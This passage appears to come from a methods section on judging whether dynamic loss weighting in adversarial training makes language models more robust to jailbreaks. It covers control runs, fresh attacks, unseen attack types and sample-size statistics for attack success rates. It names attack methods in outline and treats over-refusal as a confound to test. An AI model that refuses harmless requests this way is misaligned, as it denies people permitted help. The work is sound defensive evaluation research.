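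3. Record the dynamic run's weights at every step, then train a new model with the weights fixed at their average. If it does as well, the rule merely found a good constant. The two-step example above shows that the plain average can miss the equivalent constant, so average the later part of the run as a second check.
4. Replay the recorded schedule in a run with a new random seed. The weights follow the old values step by step and ignore the new losses. If the replay does as well as the dynamic rule, the schedule helps but the feedback doesn't.
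5. Repeat the dynamic rule, the best fixed weight, the average and the replay with several seeds each. A single pair of runs cannot separate a better method from a lucky run.
6. Compare whole trade-off curves, with several settings for each method. A rule that gains two points of utility and loses a point of robustness may only have moved along the curve that fixed weights already trace. In the translation experiments, the ranking of three dynamic methods changed with the weight that the score gave to each language.
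7. Attack each trained model afresh, with the same search budget. Stored attacks aimed at another model can make a defence look robust when it has only changed. Include attacks that don't need gradients, to detect gradient masking.
8. To rule out gains limited to the training attack, include attack types that training never used, such as rewriting attacks if training used embedding-space attacks.
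9. To rule out gains that come from over-refusal, test harmless requests that sound dangerous and do not appear in the training data.

Running the four methods in step 5 with five seeds each takes 20 runs. Tuning adds 21 runs for each side, for a total of about 60. That is too many for most pretraining experiments but plausible for fine-tuning runs as short as CAT's.

Step 4 has a rough precedent in research on pretraining data. Zhao, Miao and colleagues (*REGMIX-D*, 2026) trained hundreds of tiny models on different data mixtures and used their losses to predict which mixture would work best at each stage of a larger run. One version fixes the whole schedule in advance, and the other updates the mixture at five points during training, using the larger model's losses. On 13 tasks, a constant mixture averaged 47.41, the schedule fixed in advance 48.09 and the schedule updated during training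 48.44. About two-thirds of the gain came from having a schedule and one-third from updating it during training. However, the constant mixture was chosen using an older prediction method, not a grid of full-size runs, so it may not be the best constant.

### How many prompts and runs the comparison needs

Small test sets can undo all this care. Several of the chat-model results above rest on 40 harmful prompts, where an ASR of 5% means two successes and an ASR of 10% means four. The 95% confidence intervals (by Wilson's method, which suits small counts) are:

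| Successes out of 40 | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 4.0% to 23.1% |

The intervals overlap almost completely. If both models were equally vulnerable, six successful attacks would split at least as unevenly as two and four about 68% of the time. Even zero successes out of 40 are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7%.

To tell true rates of 5% and 10% apart, a study needs about 435 prompts per model. That gives it an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The calculation is

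$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

with p₁ = 0.05, p₂ = 0.10 and p̄ = 0.075 as their average. With 40 prompts and one model at 5%, the other would need a true rate of about 28% for the same chance of detection.

Testing both models on the same prompts reduces the number of prompts needed. If every prompt that breaks the more robust model also breaks the other, about 160 are enough. Real comparisons probably need between 160 and 435.

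Repeated attempts on the same prompt add less information than attempts on different prompts, because they tend to succeed or fail together. For example, 200 attempts, five on each of 40 prompts, carry about as much information as one attempt on each of 67 independent prompts if the correlation between attempts on the same prompt is 0.5.

Choosing the best setting on the test prompts biases the comparison. If seven models all have a true ASR of 10%, the lowest ASR measured among them on 40 prompts will be about 4% on average. This favors whichever method was tried with more settings, so researchers should choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

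Testing on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. The released and retrained CAT versions of Llama-3 differed by five points of ASR. If chance variation between runs explains that gap, the standard deviation between runs is about 3.5 points, though two runs give only a rough estimate. Detecting a true five-point advantage would then take about nine training runs of each method, even with unlimited prompts.
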